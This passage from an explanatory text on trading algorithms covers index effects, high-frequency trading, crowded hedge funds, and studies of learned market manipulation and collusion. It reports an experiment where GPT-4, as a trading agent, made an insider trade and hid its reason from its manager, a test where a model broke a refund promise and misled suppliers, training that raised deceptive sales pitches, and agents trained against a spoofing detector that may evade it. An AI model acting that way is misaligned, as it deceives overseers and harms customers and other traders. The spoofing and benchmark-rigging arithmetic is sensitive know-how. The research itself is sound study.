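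The published version, Greenwood and Sammon (2025), gives 7.4% for additions in the 1990s and less than 1% for the past decade, and finds a decline in other index families too. S&P Global, whose index business maintains the S&P 500, reached a similar conclusion about changes to the index between 1995 and June 2021.

Only part of the earlier gain reversed. In the early 1990s, the average added share peaked at 7.5% above the market six trading days after the announcement. It fell to 6% by the fifteenth day and stayed there for the rest of the 100 days Greenwood and Sammon tracked. In the 2000s, the peak was 4.1%, and about half of that disappeared within six weeks. So an order with no news behind it can have a lasting effect on the price. One likely reason is that index funds keep the shares they buy, which leaves fewer for others.

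The decline is surprising because the funds' orders grew. In the early 1990s, the tracking funds in the data bought almost none of an added company's shares, but by the end of the period they bought over 6%. The decline happened partly because more of the added companies now move up from S&P's index of mid-sized companies, and funds that track that index have to sell the shares just as S&P 500 funds have to buy them. By the 2010s, companies that moved up this way lost an average of 2.6% relative to the market.

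Greenwood and Sammon also credit investors who stand ready to sell to the index funds. Total institutional ownership of an added company barely changes, which suggests that other professional investors supply most of the shares. Trading has also become more concentrated on the day of the change, which makes it easier for buyers and sellers to find each other. That day's share of trading in the surrounding two months rose from about 15% in the 1990s to almost 30% in the 2010s.

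A third possibility is that traders buy even earlier. In the months before the announcement, shares that later joined the index rose 6.4% relative to the market in the 1990s and 11.6% in the 2010s. If early buyers caused the increase, index funds would still be paying for it, and a study that measured prices only from the announcement would miss the cost. The evidence is ambiguous, because a company whose shares have risen a lot is also more likely to be chosen. It is also hard to predict which companies will be added. In the last decade of the data, the average addition was only about the fiftieth largest company outside the index.

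An algorithm trained on data from the 1990s would have found a real pattern with a sound explanation, but by the 2010s the average gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Fast traders and large orders

Most large orders are not announced. An investment fund that wants a million shares usually splits the order into thousands of small ones and spreads them over hours or days so that other traders don't notice. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second, have an incentive to detect these orders. If purchases and sales were equally likely and independent, ten trades in a row would all be purchases only about once in a thousand times, so a long run of purchases suggests one large buyer.

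Hirschey (2021), in *Do High-Frequency Traders Anticipate Buying and Selling Pressure?*, found that high-frequency traders' aggressive purchases and sales, which execute immediately against waiting orders, came before similar trades by other investors. The effect was stronger when other investors found it harder to disguise their orders. Some firms' trades were consistently the best predictors of other investors' orders, which fits the idea that some firms specialise in anticipation or are better at it.

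*High Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* (van Kervel and Menkveld, 2019) suggests that high-frequency traders lower the cost of a large order before they raise it. The study found that they first trade against the order, selling while the institution buys. For the orders that turn out to carry the most information, they eventually switch to buying alongside the institution. According to FindKnowDo's practitioner summary, *Study Considers Effect of High-Frequency Trading on Large Institutional Orders*, the study used orders from four institutions in Swedish shares between 2011 and 2013. The switch came when an order took longer than a few hours, and the institutions' costs were lower before it.

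The fast traders' later purchases in this study differ from the trade in the worked example. If the institution has discovered that a share is worth £105, a fast trader who copies it at £102 moves the price towards that value, and the gain should last. The fast trader takes part of the profit from the institution that did the research. Prices become accurate sooner, but research becomes less profitable, so institutions may eventually do less of it. Van Kervel and Menkveld find that investors appear to respond by weighing the benefit of trading faster on their information against the risk that fast traders will detect them.

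Hall calls this practice back-running, and says that fast algorithms also submit small orders to test how the market responds. He adds that these algorithms have not historically relied on deep learning. People who wanted to predict order flow had therefore already written ordinary programs that behaved this way, and a neural network trained on profit could rediscover this well-tested strategy.

### When announcing an order lowers its cost

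Anticipation of a fund's orders does not always harm the fund. Some investors deliberately announce their orders in advance, a practice called sunshine trading. Potential sellers can infer from the announcement that the buyer has no special information about the company, so they can sell at a small premium without worrying that they have missed something.

In the worked example, suppose the fund announces its purchase a week ahead, and so many holders offer to sell that it now takes 2,000,000 shares to raise the price by £1. The fund pushes the price only to £100.50 and pays £100.25 on average, which saves it £750,000 compared with the £101 average for a secret order. The algorithm can still buy 200,000 shares first and sell them during the fund's purchase, but it now gains £50,000 instead of £200,000. Even if this costs the fund £50,000, the fund is still £700,000 better off than with a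 secret order that nobody anticipated.

The result depends on how many people are willing to take the other side. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, a distressed seller benefits from an announcement if the other large traders have enough unused capacity. When one of three large traders is in distress, the other two start buying immediately if each was using less than half its limit. If they were using more, they sell first and prey on the third. The model also implies that traders won't always leave enough capacity free, because keeping money idle is expensive and worth doing only if crises sometimes produce bargains.

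In the same model, halting trade and then filling all orders at a single price reduces the fall, because predators can no longer sell a little at each price on the way down. Major exchanges end each trading day with auctions that also fill orders at a single price, and many index funds trade in them.

An algorithm that maximises profit may therefore lower or raise the costs of a fund whose orders are predictable, depending on whether it earns more by holding shares ready to sell to the fund or by buying ahead of it and pushing up the price. The designer may not know which strategy the algorithm has learned, since both involve buying shares before the fund does and selling them to it later.

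### Crowded positions in August 2007

Many small traders can have the same effect as one large one if their models choose the same shares. In the week of 6 August 2007, several US hedge funds that picked shares by computer model suffered large, sudden losses. Khandani and Lo studied the episode in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) by simulating a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day the strategy bought shares that had lagged the market the day before and shorted those that had beaten it.

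The simulated strategy lost 1.16% on the Tuesday, 2.83% on the Wednesday and 2.86% on the Thursday, then gained 5.92% on the Friday. Funds that traded with borrowed money had much larger swings. With $8 of positions for each $1 of capital, a fund running the strategy would have lost about a quarter of its money in three days and gained about 24% on the fourth. A fund that held on would have ended the four days about 7% down, while one that closed its positions on Thursday evening would have missed Friday's gain and remained down by about a quarter.

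Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps because it needed cash after losses elsewhere. Its sales pushed down the prices of the shares it owned, and its purchases to close short positions pushed up the prices of the shares it had bet against. Other funds held similar portfolios, so they lost money too, and some also cut their positions. When the selling stopped, prices recovered. Khandani and Lo presented this as a hypothesis because they could not see the funds' holdings and inferred it from the pattern of returns.

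They also offered an explanation for why the funds had borrowed so much. The simulated strategy's average daily return had shrunk from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, so a fund had to take larger positions to keep up its profits. McLean and Pontiff's finding that returns fall after publication describes a slow loss of profit, but August 2007 shows that competition can also make the remaining profit riskier to earn.

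Crowding can inflate a strategy's record before the losses come. As new money flows into the same shares, it raises the value of earlier funds' holdings. Those funds book the increase as profit, just as the algorithm in the worked example booked £440,000 while the fund's order was still supporting the price. This can happen without any fund anticipating another's orders. A backtest that ended in July 2007 would have included any gains from crowding but none of the losses when funds later sold.

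### A merger tip in a simulated firm

Profit from trading on private news lasts longer, and a language model can recognise such news in an ordinary e-mail. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as a trading agent in a simulated firm. They reported the results in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*.

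GPT-4 managed the firm's share portfolio and could read messages, look up information and place trades. The researchers put it under pressure. Its manager wrote that the firm was doing badly and needed much better results, its searches found no good trades, and a colleague predicted a difficult quarter. Then another trader told it about an unannounced merger between two companies and warned that the manager would not approve of trading on inside information.

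GPT-4 bought the shares in about three-quarters of the runs. In most of those runs, it hid its real reason when it reported the trade to its manager. Removing sources of pressure made the insider trade less common. So did instructions that forbade illegal acts, but even a strong ban on insider trading specifically did not eliminate it.

These rates come from one scenario that the researchers designed to tempt the model, with no real money or law enforcement, so they don't estimate how often a deployed agent would do the same. GPT-4 is also several generations old. But the experiment does help separate misconduct caused by ignorance of a rule from misconduct despite knowledge of it. An algorithm trained only on price data cannot distinguish prohibited information, because nothing in the data identifies it. GPT-4 had received the warning and could explain what insider trading was, but in this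 experiment that knowledge did not reliably change its choice.

The cause also differs from the one in reinforcement learning. The profit goal came from instructions and messages, not from training GPT-4 on the profits from these trades. The model's earlier training determined how much weight it gave to those instructions and messages. A firm can therefore create this kind of incentive in an afternoon by writing a forceful prompt, without doing any training itself.

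### Newer models with a profit goal

Tests since then have mostly used other businesses. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives models a simulated vending machine business to run for a year. Its *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 behaved when told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model made more money than any Andon Labs had tested before. It also promised a customer a refund for an out-of-date snack and then decided not to pay, and it misled suppliers to get lower prices.

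The test did not involve financial markets, and its instruction practically encouraged deception. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that the customers are simulated. The result is still relevant to trading firms because the most profitable model in the test was also willing to deceive. A firm that compared models only by final balance would have chosen that model without learning about the refund.

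In *Chat Bankman-Fried*, Claudia Biancotti and colleagues (2024) asked a range of language models to act as the chief executive of a financial firm that could use its customers' money to repay company debts. The models differed widely in how often they took the money. Higher expected profits and weaker regulation changed their choices in the directions economists would predict for people, but by different amounts in each model.

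Training a model for commercial success can also make it more deceptive, even when no one instructs it to deceive. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained small language models to write sales pitches, using simulated customers' reactions as feedback. In one comparison, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. The customers rewarded persuasive pitches, and some of the most persuasive made false claims about the product. The sales figures did not separate out purchases caused by false claims, and any customer who later found out could not return the product and lower the score.

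## Algorithms that learn to manipulate prices

A trading algorithm can deceive with its orders, much as the sales models in El and Zou's experiment learned to deceive with words. Several research teams have built simulated markets in which a program can learn to do this. Adding simulated traders who react to orders makes a backtest more realistic, but the program can then learn to deceive those traders.

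### Orders that look innocent one at a time

Suppose a trader owns 1,000 shares that trade at £10.00. She places orders to buy 5,000 more at £9.98, just below the highest existing bid. Other traders see what looks like heavy demand and raise their own bids, and the price climbs to £10.05. She then sells her 1,000 shares for an extra £50 and cancels the buy orders. This is called spoofing. Its individual steps also occur in honest trading, where people buy, sell, place limit orders and cancel them when they change their minds.

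*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) illustrates the problem with eight actions. A trader buys at the market price, places three limit orders to buy, sells at the market price and then cancels the three orders. That sequence is consistent with spoofing. In a second sequence, the trader takes the same eight actions in a different order, placing a limit order and canceling it, selling, placing two more limit orders, buying, and then canceling those two orders. Spoofing can't explain the second sequence, because the trader bought rather than sold while the waiting orders were propping up the price. A check that examines each order by itself or only counts cancellations will therefore miss spoofing.

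### A learner that can cancel its orders

Byrd's simulated market contained 500 random traders, who bid and offered around a private estimate of the share's value, and 500 value traders, who bought when the price was below their estimate and sold when it was above. Another ten were order-book traders, fast programs that predicted the next price move by comparing waiting buy and sell orders. A false order could directly fool only the order-book traders.

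Byrd put an agent into this market that was trained by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table estimating the future reward from taking each action in each situation. Up to seven yes-or-no facts described the situation, such as whether the agent held shares, whether it had unfilled orders, and whether selling now would meet its profit target, so there were at most 128 situations.

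The unrestricted agent had six actions. It could buy at once, sell everything, place a bid slightly below the current price, cancel its unfilled orders, replace them with new ones, or do nothing. The reward was the dollar gain or loss each time it sold its holding, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. A restricted version could only buy at once, sell, or do nothing.

A false bid earns nothing by itself and incurs a message fee, but a profit-seeking agent can learn to place one because of what tends to happen next. Suppose the agent holds shares that it could sell for a $500 profit if the price rose a little, and the chance of that rise is 20% if it waits and 70% if it first places a large bid. With a $1 fee and no other costs, the expected profit is $100 from waiting and $349 from bidding. After enough trials, the table will contain roughly those numbers, so the agent will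 prefer the bid without needing any concept of demand or of another trader's beliefs.

Byrd trained each agent for ten simulated market days and then measured its results over ten more. The restricted agent made an average of $405 a day. The unrestricted one made $61,764 a day with bids of 2,500 shares, the size Byrd used in the final comparison, and $120,997 with bids of 1,500. It occasionally suffered catastrophic losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when somebody traded against its false bids.

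Byrd tested whether this was spoofing with a neural network. Byrd had written a spoofing program by hand, run it in the market, and trained the network to distinguish its behaviour from that of the other traders. The network scores an agent's last 20 messages to the exchange from 0 to 1 by how closely they resemble spoofing. On about 522,000 sequences not used in training, of which about 17,000 came from the spoofing program, it missed one spoofing sequence and raised 36 false alarms. The restricted agent's average score was 0.000, while the unrestricted agent averaged 0.755 across all the bid sizes, close to the 0.842 of a second hand-written spoofer that used the same actions.

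Nobody had instructed the agent to spoof or rewarded it for doing so, but its available actions included those needed for spoofing. The restricted agent could not place or cancel a waiting bid, so its low reading was nearly guaranteed.

### Using the detector to change what the agent learns

Removing the ability to cancel orders would hamper market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell and need to move their quotes when prices change. Byrd instead left all six actions available and used the detector to guide the agent in two separate ways.

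The first is reward shaping. When the agent closes a profitable position, its reward r becomes

r′ = r × (1 − detector reading)

A $1,000 profit counts in full if the reading is 0, but as only $100 if the reading is 0.9. The formula can shrink a reward but can't turn it into a penalty, so spoofing may still be the best choice if it is profitable enough. The unrestricted agent earned about 150 times as much as the restricted one, and the reading would have to exceed 0.993 to cancel out that advantage.

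The second method, action reranking, changes the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. Byrd's agents picked actions at random, giving each a weight of e^Q, where Q is the action's number in the table, so actions with a higher Q were more likely. Under reranking, the program adds each candidate action in turn to the agent's recent history, runs the detector on the result, and multiplies Q by one minus the detector's reading before calculating the weights. If placing another bid has a Q of 2 and doing nothing has a Q of 1, the agent would place the bid 73% of the time without reranking. If the bid would bring the reading to 0.9, and the Q for doing nothing stays at 1, the bid's Q drops to 0.2 and the agent places it 31% of the time.

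Reranking discourages a suspicious action without forbidding it. Even at a reading of 1, the bid in this example keeps a 27% chance. When an action's Q is negative, multiplying it by a small fraction brings it closer to zero, which makes the suspicious action more likely. This matters little in the case Byrd wanted to prevent, where spoofing looks profitable to the agent.

Both methods sharply reduced the detector's readings. The agent with reranking had an average reading of 0.043 and earned $21,871 a day, while the agent with reward shaping averaged 0.072 and earned $19,987. Neither suffered the catastrophic losses of the unguided agent. Byrd concludes that the guided agents made good profits without learning to spoof, with spoofing defined as a high detector reading.

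### Losses beside the guided agents

The results for the other traders weaken that conclusion. The table gives average daily profits in dollars. Byrd reports the order-book trader nearest the exchange separately. Each figure in the next-to-last column appears to be the average per trader for the other nine, because the market's total gains and losses add up to about zero only if the figures are read that way.

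| Agent in the market | Detector reading | Agent's profit | Each of nine order-book traders | Fastest order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 | 2,123 |
| Hand-written spoofer with the same actions | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 | −14,827 |
| Unrestricted | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 | −214,718 |
| Guided by reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 | −12,070 |
| Guided by reward shaping | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 | −10,882 |

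The nine order-book traders lost about 48 times as much when they traded alongside a guided agent as when they traded alongside the restricted one. The fastest order-book trader made money in the restricted agent's market, but lost nearly as much to the guided agents as to the hand-written spoofer. Based on these losses, the guided agents' market looks like a milder version of a spoofed market.

Occasional spoofing of the kind the detector recognises would not account for the guided agents' profits of $20,000 a day. The detector's readings for these agents were about 5% and 9% of its reading for the hand-written spoofer. If profits were proportional to the readings, that much spoofing would have earned between $2,000 and $5,000 a day.

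The agents may have learned a form of spoofing that the detector misses. All of the detector's examples of spoofing came from versions of a single hand-written program. The final detector's only inputs are whether each message places or cancels an order and whether the order is to buy or sell. Byrd dropped the other details, including prices and quantities, because they didn't improve accuracy on the hand-written spoofer. Training an agent against such a detector rewards it for finding whatever the detector misses. The agent might, for example, leave a large bid in place for longer, or send harmless messages between the suspicious ones.

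The guided agents' large bids may have been genuine offers to buy rather than spoofs. Genuine bids also make demand look stronger, and the order-book traders would respond to them in the same way. The restricted agent could not place waiting bids, so comparing it with the guided agents mixes the effects of spoofing and of using limit orders. The experiment lacks a comparison with an agent that places equally large bids but can't cancel them until they have had a fair chance to trade. It would also help to know how often the guided agents' bids were filled and how often the agents cancelled them just after a sale.

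The claim that the guided agents still spoofed is therefore an inference from other traders' losses, and Byrd does not make it. He acknowledges that guidance can inhibit only the behaviour that the detector recognises, and suggests using several detectors together. He also cites Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman (2020), who trained a spoofer to pass as a market maker while a detector learned to tell the two apart.

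The table also shows that the spoofer gains only a small part of what other traders lose. When trading alongside the unrestricted agent, the ten order-book traders together lost about $7 million a day. The agent kept $61,764 of that, and nearly all the rest went to the random and value traders, who sold to the order-book traders at inflated prices or bought from them at low prices.

### Models that begin with manipulation

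Earlier work examined when manipulation is worthwhile for a trader who already knows how to do it. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) represented a rising market as a small grid. Each square stands for a level of growth in the trader's portfolio, and the trader moves between squares by buying or selling two contracts. One square is blocked because too few people are willing to trade. Spoofing moves the blocked square and can open a shorter route to the goal.

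When every move carried the same penalty, the best plan used spoofing from most squares. From one of them, it reached the goal in two steps, compared with four for an honest trader. Raising the penalty for a manipulative action from 1 to 4.53 made honest trading the only optimal behaviour. Making spoofing unreliable was less effective. It remained among the best actions in some squares even when it moved the obstacle only one time in ten.

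This model fines every manipulative action, as though the regulator always caught the trader, and the required size of the fine depends on arbitrary units. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues also acknowledge that manipulation might not be optimal on a different grid. Because they supplied the manipulative actions and decided what each would achieve, their result cannot show that a learner would discover spoofing. Byrd's experiment goes further because the agent had to combine two ordinary actions, placing a bid and cancelling it.

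### How liquidity weakens a false order

A market is liquid if people can trade large quantities quickly without moving the price much. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues simulated nine markets with different amounts of liquidity. Each had 12 random traders, 12 traders who learned from recent orders, a market maker and a spoofer. Every time the spoofer arrived, it placed a false order to buy 200 units at one tick (the smallest price step) below the best bid, and offered to sell one unit. It could choose only the price of that one unit.

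The learning traders estimate the chance that a bid at a given price will succeed. Completed orders and offers to sell count in favour if they were at that price or lower, and unfilled bids count against if they were at that price or higher. Suppose a trader evaluating a bid of 99 has four pieces of evidence in favour and one against, which gives an estimate of 80%. A false order to buy 200 units then appears at 100. If this order counts as only 20 failed bids because it is short-lived, the estimate falls to 4 in 25, or 16%, and the trader bids more than 100 to be sure of buying.

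A market maker can undo much of this. If it has recently offered 20 units at 99 or less, the evidence becomes 24 in favour and 21 against, and the estimate recovers to 53%. Its offers also compete with the spoofer's, because traders who have raised their bids will buy from whoever offers the lowest price. The spoofer then has to lower its price to sell anything.

Gu and colleagues tested three spoofers: a simple one that always sold one tick above the estimated value, one whose selling price they tuned by trying a range of values, and one that learned its price by reinforcement learning. All three made a profit in all nine markets, but spoofing was much more profitable where liquidity was low. The tuned spoofer's best price was 10 ticks above the estimated value in the most liquid market and 140 ticks above it in the least liquid one. It made more sales in liquid markets but earned less on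 each.

Speed also mattered more in liquid markets. In the most liquid market, a spoofer that returned to the market about every 50 time steps earned 34.5% more than one that returned about every 167 steps. In the least liquid market, it earned 12.6% more. The slower spoofer sold less, and other traders were more likely to accept its false order before it could withdraw it.

As in Byrd's market, the traders who watched the order book generally lost, and the random traders gained. The simple spoofer was an exception because it sold so cheaply that the learning traders often ended up better off than they would have been without it.

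These results suggest that regulators could reduce spoofing by encouraging liquidity. Gu and colleagues note that Martínez-Miranda and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in a later version of their work, because a manipulator can also complete its trades faster in a liquid market. The simulation also favours the defence, because its market maker sets prices from an estimate of the asset's value that no order can influence. A real market maker infers the value partly from other people's orders, so a false order may move its quotes along with everyone else's.

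### Trading at a loss to move a benchmark

Many contracts pay out according to a benchmark, a reference price or rate calculated from market data. Loans worth more than $300 trillion once depended on LIBOR, an estimate of the interest rate at which banks could borrow from one another. Banks supplied the figures themselves, and several parties were later convicted of rigging the rate. Newer benchmarks mostly use prices from actual trades, so a manipulator has to trade to move them, usually at a bad price.

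Suppose a contract pays its owner according to a share's average price over the last half-hour of the day, weighted by the number of shares in each trade. Other people trade 90,000 shares at £10.00 in that half-hour. A trader who owns contracts on 500,000 shares buys another 10,000 shares at £10.50. The benchmark becomes

(90,000 × £10.00 + 10,000 × £10.50) / 100,000 = £10.05

The contracts pay an extra 5p for each of 500,000 shares, or £25,000. The 10,000 shares are still worth £10.00 each, so the trader loses £5,000 on them and makes £20,000 overall. The people who sold to the trader gained £5,000, and whoever was on the other side of the contracts lost £25,000.

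The same arithmetic shows which benchmarks are vulnerable. Let V be the total number of shares traded in the half-hour, H the number of shares the contracts cover, w the manipulator's fraction of the trading and d the amount it overpays per share. The benchmark moves by w × d, so the contracts gain H × w × d. The manipulator overpays on w × V shares, which costs V × w × d. The net profit is

w × d × (H − V)

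Manipulating the benchmark is profitable whenever the contracts cover more shares than all traders combined trade while the benchmark is being set. A benchmark is therefore easiest to exploit when people hold large contracts on a thinly traded asset. The formula assumes that nobody else's prices change. If other traders follow the price up, the benchmark moves further and manipulation becomes profitable with smaller contracts.

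Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, simulated such a market with ten ordinary traders and one manipulator. The asset's value averaged 100,000 ticks. The manipulator could hold at most 10 units, but its outside contracts covered 40. It could shift its orders by 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 ticks in the direction that helped those contracts. The researchers looked for equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no trader could do better by switching alone. In every setting they explored, they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator shifted its orders by 2,500 ticks, or 2.5% of the asset's average value.

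The manipulator lost money in the market but gained more than that on its contracts. The ordinary traders gained from its bad prices, so they had no reason to avoid it or complain. The people on the other side of the contracts lost money, and they may never have traded in that market. Shearer and colleagues also found that the market's total gains from trade fell, because the manipulator's prices led others to take holdings that suited them less well.

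In that study, the researchers wrote the manipulator's strategy themselves. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) added strategies that a program had found by deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network in place of a table. The pattern of gains and losses was the same. Gu and colleagues cite this work to illustrate that a learner whose only goal is profit can find manipulative practices.

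Whether an algorithm would learn this strategy depends on which profits count towards its score. In the worked example, if the firm scores the algorithm only on its own share trades, it records a loss of £5,000 and learns to avoid such purchases. If the score covers the whole account, including the contracts, the same trade earns £20,000 and training reinforces it. Firms often have good reasons to use the wider score, since an algorithm that manages a portfolio needs to take all its holdings into account. A monitor that searches for suspiciously profitable trades would not flag the manipulative ones, because they lose money.

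### Profiting from price impact alone

A recent experiment replaced the other traders with a formula for price impact. In studies of real markets, price impact grows more slowly than order size. An order four times as large might move the price only twice as far, and a trader could in principle profit from the difference.

Suppose a purchase of 1,000 shares raises the price by 10p and a sale of 4,000 lowers it by 20p. Each order is filled at the midpoint of the prices before and after it. A trader buys 1,000 shares four times, which raises the price from £100.00 to £100.40, and pays an average of £100.20. Then she sells all 4,000 at once. The price drops to £100.20, she receives an average of £100.30, and she makes £400 before other costs. If the price change were proportional to order size, the sale would bring the price back to £100.00 and she would break even.

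In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained a deep reinforcement learning agent in this kind of market without giving it the impact formula. The agent had 21 steps and had to finish with no shares. After 500 practice runs, it bought in the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last one.

Tsaknaki and colleagues compared the learning agent with a trader who knew the correct form of the formula but had to estimate its parameters from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. Which did better depended on the size of random price movements. When the movements were small, the estimates were accurate and the trader with the formula did better. At an intermediate level, the agent did better, partly because errors in the estimates led the other trader to underestimate how much the scheme could earn. At the highest level, which the researchers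 based on the actual volatility of Microsoft's shares in April 2018, neither the agent nor a trader who knew the formula and its exact parameters made a profit distinguishable from zero in 1,000 test runs.

The agent's habit of buying first is also weaker evidence of discovery than it seems. The reward formula credits the agent with the price times the quantity whenever it buys, so it favours buying at each step whatever the effect on later prices. Tsaknaki and colleagues report that when they reversed the sign, the agent sold first. The opposite trades that completed the scheme came from the requirement to end with no shares.

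Tsaknaki and colleagues contrast their work with a 2020 study by Takanobu Mizuta, in which a genetic algorithm, a method that repeatedly varies and selects strategies, profited from simulated trend-followers by buying until they joined in and then selling to them. Mizuta's result depends on traders who chase rising prices, whereas their own buy-then-sell scheme depends on an impact formula that stays the same however often someone exploits it.

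### From simulated traders to real ones

Together these experiments show that an algorithm can learn to manipulate a market without being explicitly rewarded for manipulation, if the market contains an opportunity and the algorithm has suitable actions. Byrd's agent needed only a small table and ten days of practice, so the ability does not depend on advanced AI. It is much less clear how often real markets would offer the same opportunity.

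The simulated victims are unusually easy to exploit. Nine of Byrd's order-book traders lost an average of $756,587 each per day and used the same strategy again the next morning. A real firm would change its program or stop trading well before then. Byrd's agent was also much faster than these traders. Its messages reached the exchange in 33 billionths of a second, while theirs took at least 21 millionths, over 600 times as long. The agent therefore had plenty of time to cancel a false bid before anyone could accept it.

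Designers also made the search for a manipulative strategy much shorter. Gu and colleagues fixed the false order at 200 units and left the learner to choose a selling price. Byrd gave his agent a single action that cancelled old bids and placed new ones near the current price, as a spoofer needs to do when the market moves. An agent that had to choose every price, quantity and moment would face far more possible sequences of actions, and would lose money on failed experiments if it learned in a live market.

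However, real traders do respond to false orders, or people could not have made money from spoofing for years. Gu and colleagues cite Navinder Sarao, who placed $200 million of orders betting that the market would fall, changed or cancelled them 19,000 times and made $40 million. The US futures regulator filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, according to Byrd, including one that ended in a record $920 million settlement. A strategy learned against simulated traders could work in a real market if the people or programs there responded even roughly as the simulated ones did.

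None of these studies reports a learning algorithm that discovered manipulation by itself in a live market. The lack of a public case is only modestly reassuring, because outsiders could hardly detect one. Public order data are anonymous, as Byrd points out, so outsiders can't tell whether the trader who cancelled a large bid is the one who had just sold. The firm running the algorithm can tell, because it has a record of every order the algorithm sent. It can count how often the algorithm cancels large orders shortly after trading in the opposite direction, and compare that with how often its large orders are filled.

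## Learned collusion and the amplification of market shocks

Several algorithms that each pursue their own profit can cause harms that none of them would cause alone. They may learn to compete less with one another, which raises their profits at other traders' expense. They may also deepen a fall in prices, because one of them gains from the fall or because many sell at once. Researchers have produced learned collusion only in simulations, and an algorithm that worsens a crisis for profit is still a conjecture. Simultaneous selling has happened many times in real markets, with and without computers.

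### When restraint pays

Two traders know that a share is worth £12 more than its current price. Every 1,000 shares they buy between them raises the price by £1, and both pay the price that results from their combined orders. If each buys 3,000, the price rises by £6 and each gains £6 a share, or £18,000.

| A buys | B buys | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3,000 | £18,000 | £18,000 |
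| 4,000 | 3,000 | £20,000 | £15,000 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | £16,000 | £16,000 |

If the two traders meet only once, each should buy 4,000, because the larger order earns more whatever the other trader does. Both then make £16,000, although they would have made £18,000 if both had placed the smaller order.

This changes if similar opportunities recur. Suppose one comes up every day, and each trader buys 3,000 shares a day until the price rises by more than £6, and 4,000 a day after that. A trader who breaks this pattern gains £2,000 once and loses £2,000 in every later round. Restraint therefore pays if the traders expect at least one more round, and they can reach this arrangement without talking to each other.

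Other people's random orders make the arrangement harder to sustain, because a trader can't tell whether a rival or a stranger pushed up the price. Let p be the chance that the price crosses the trigger when both traders hold back, and q the chance that it does so when one of them cheats. If the game is equally likely to end after any round, restraint pays when

expected number of later rounds ≥ 1 / (q − 2p)

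Without random orders, q is 1 and p is 0, so one later round is enough. If random orders move the price with a standard deviation of £0.50, the traders need to expect about two later rounds, even with the best trigger. With a standard deviation of £2, they need to expect about 38. They would often punish each other by mistake, and each mistake ends the period of high profits.

### Learning algorithms in a similar game

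In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put learning algorithms into a more elaborate version of this game. The latest draft, a working paper from July 2025, has not passed peer review, but the *American Economic Review* has asked them to revise and resubmit it.

Each period brings a new asset that expires at the end of the period, like an option on its last day. Two or more informed traders know exactly what it will pay. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and a third group of investors ignores news and simply buys more when the price is lower. A market maker sees the combined orders of the informed and noise traders, y, but can't tell them apart. It also knows how much the third group will demand at each price, z. It sets the price p to minimise the expected value of

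(y + z)² + θ(p − v)²

where v is the asset's final value. The first term is the cost of holding whatever the others leave unmatched, and the second penalises an inaccurate price. The weight θ determines how much accuracy matters.

In the simulations, Q-learning programs with the same kind of table as Byrd's spoofing agent take the place of the informed traders. Each program's situation consists of the last period's price and value, and the current value. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

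new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α is the weight on the newest result and ρ is the weight on future profits. The programs sometimes use random order sizes, but less often as training goes on. They don't communicate, and they have no information about who their rivals are or how the market sets prices.

Dou and colleagues measure collusion by comparing the programs' average profit, π, with the profit from ordinary competition, π_N, and with each trader's share of the profit if they all acted as a single firm, π_M:

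Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

In the two-trader game, profits of £17,000 each would give a Δ of 0.5. The programs earned more than competitive profits across a wide range of market conditions. Hall, describing the 2024 version of the paper, said that in some environments the programs' profits almost matched a full cartel's.

### Threats in quiet markets

When there is little noise trading and many investors ignore news, the programs learn something close to the trigger strategy in the two-trader game. Early in training, large orders look most profitable because rivals are still choosing at random. As random choices become rarer, all the programs place large orders, compete away much of the profit, and lower their estimates of what large orders earn. Through their remaining random choices, they then learn that small orders earn more after periods of moderate price movement. Small orders produce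 another moderate price move, so the programs keep placing them. After a large price move, large orders still look most profitable, and every program switches to them. This switch works as a punishment, although the programs have no concept of punishment.

Dou and colleagues prove that this kind of equilibrium cannot exist if noise trading is too heavy, or if too few investors ignore news. In the second case, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders it receives. Informed traders then have to trade cautiously even without colluding, to avoid revealing what they know, so it is hard to tell from the price whether one of them has cheated.

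### Excessive caution in noisy markets

Under those conditions the programs still earned excess profits, but for a different reason. If noise traders happen to buy at the same time as a program, the price jumps and a large order can lose a lot of money. The program then avoids large orders, so it never gets the results that would show the loss was due to chance.

An example shows why bad luck matters more than good luck. A small order earns £10,000. A large one earns £12,000 on average, but it makes £52,000 half the time and loses £28,000 the other half. The program's estimates are correct to begin with, α is 0.1, and we can leave future profits aside. After one loss, the estimate for large orders falls to

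0.9 × £12,000 − 0.1 × £28,000 = £8,000

The estimate of £8,000 is below £10,000, so the program switches to small orders, and the estimate stays at £8,000 unless a random experiment with large orders raises it. A gain would have raised the estimate to £16,000. The program would then have kept placing large orders, and later results would have corrected the error.

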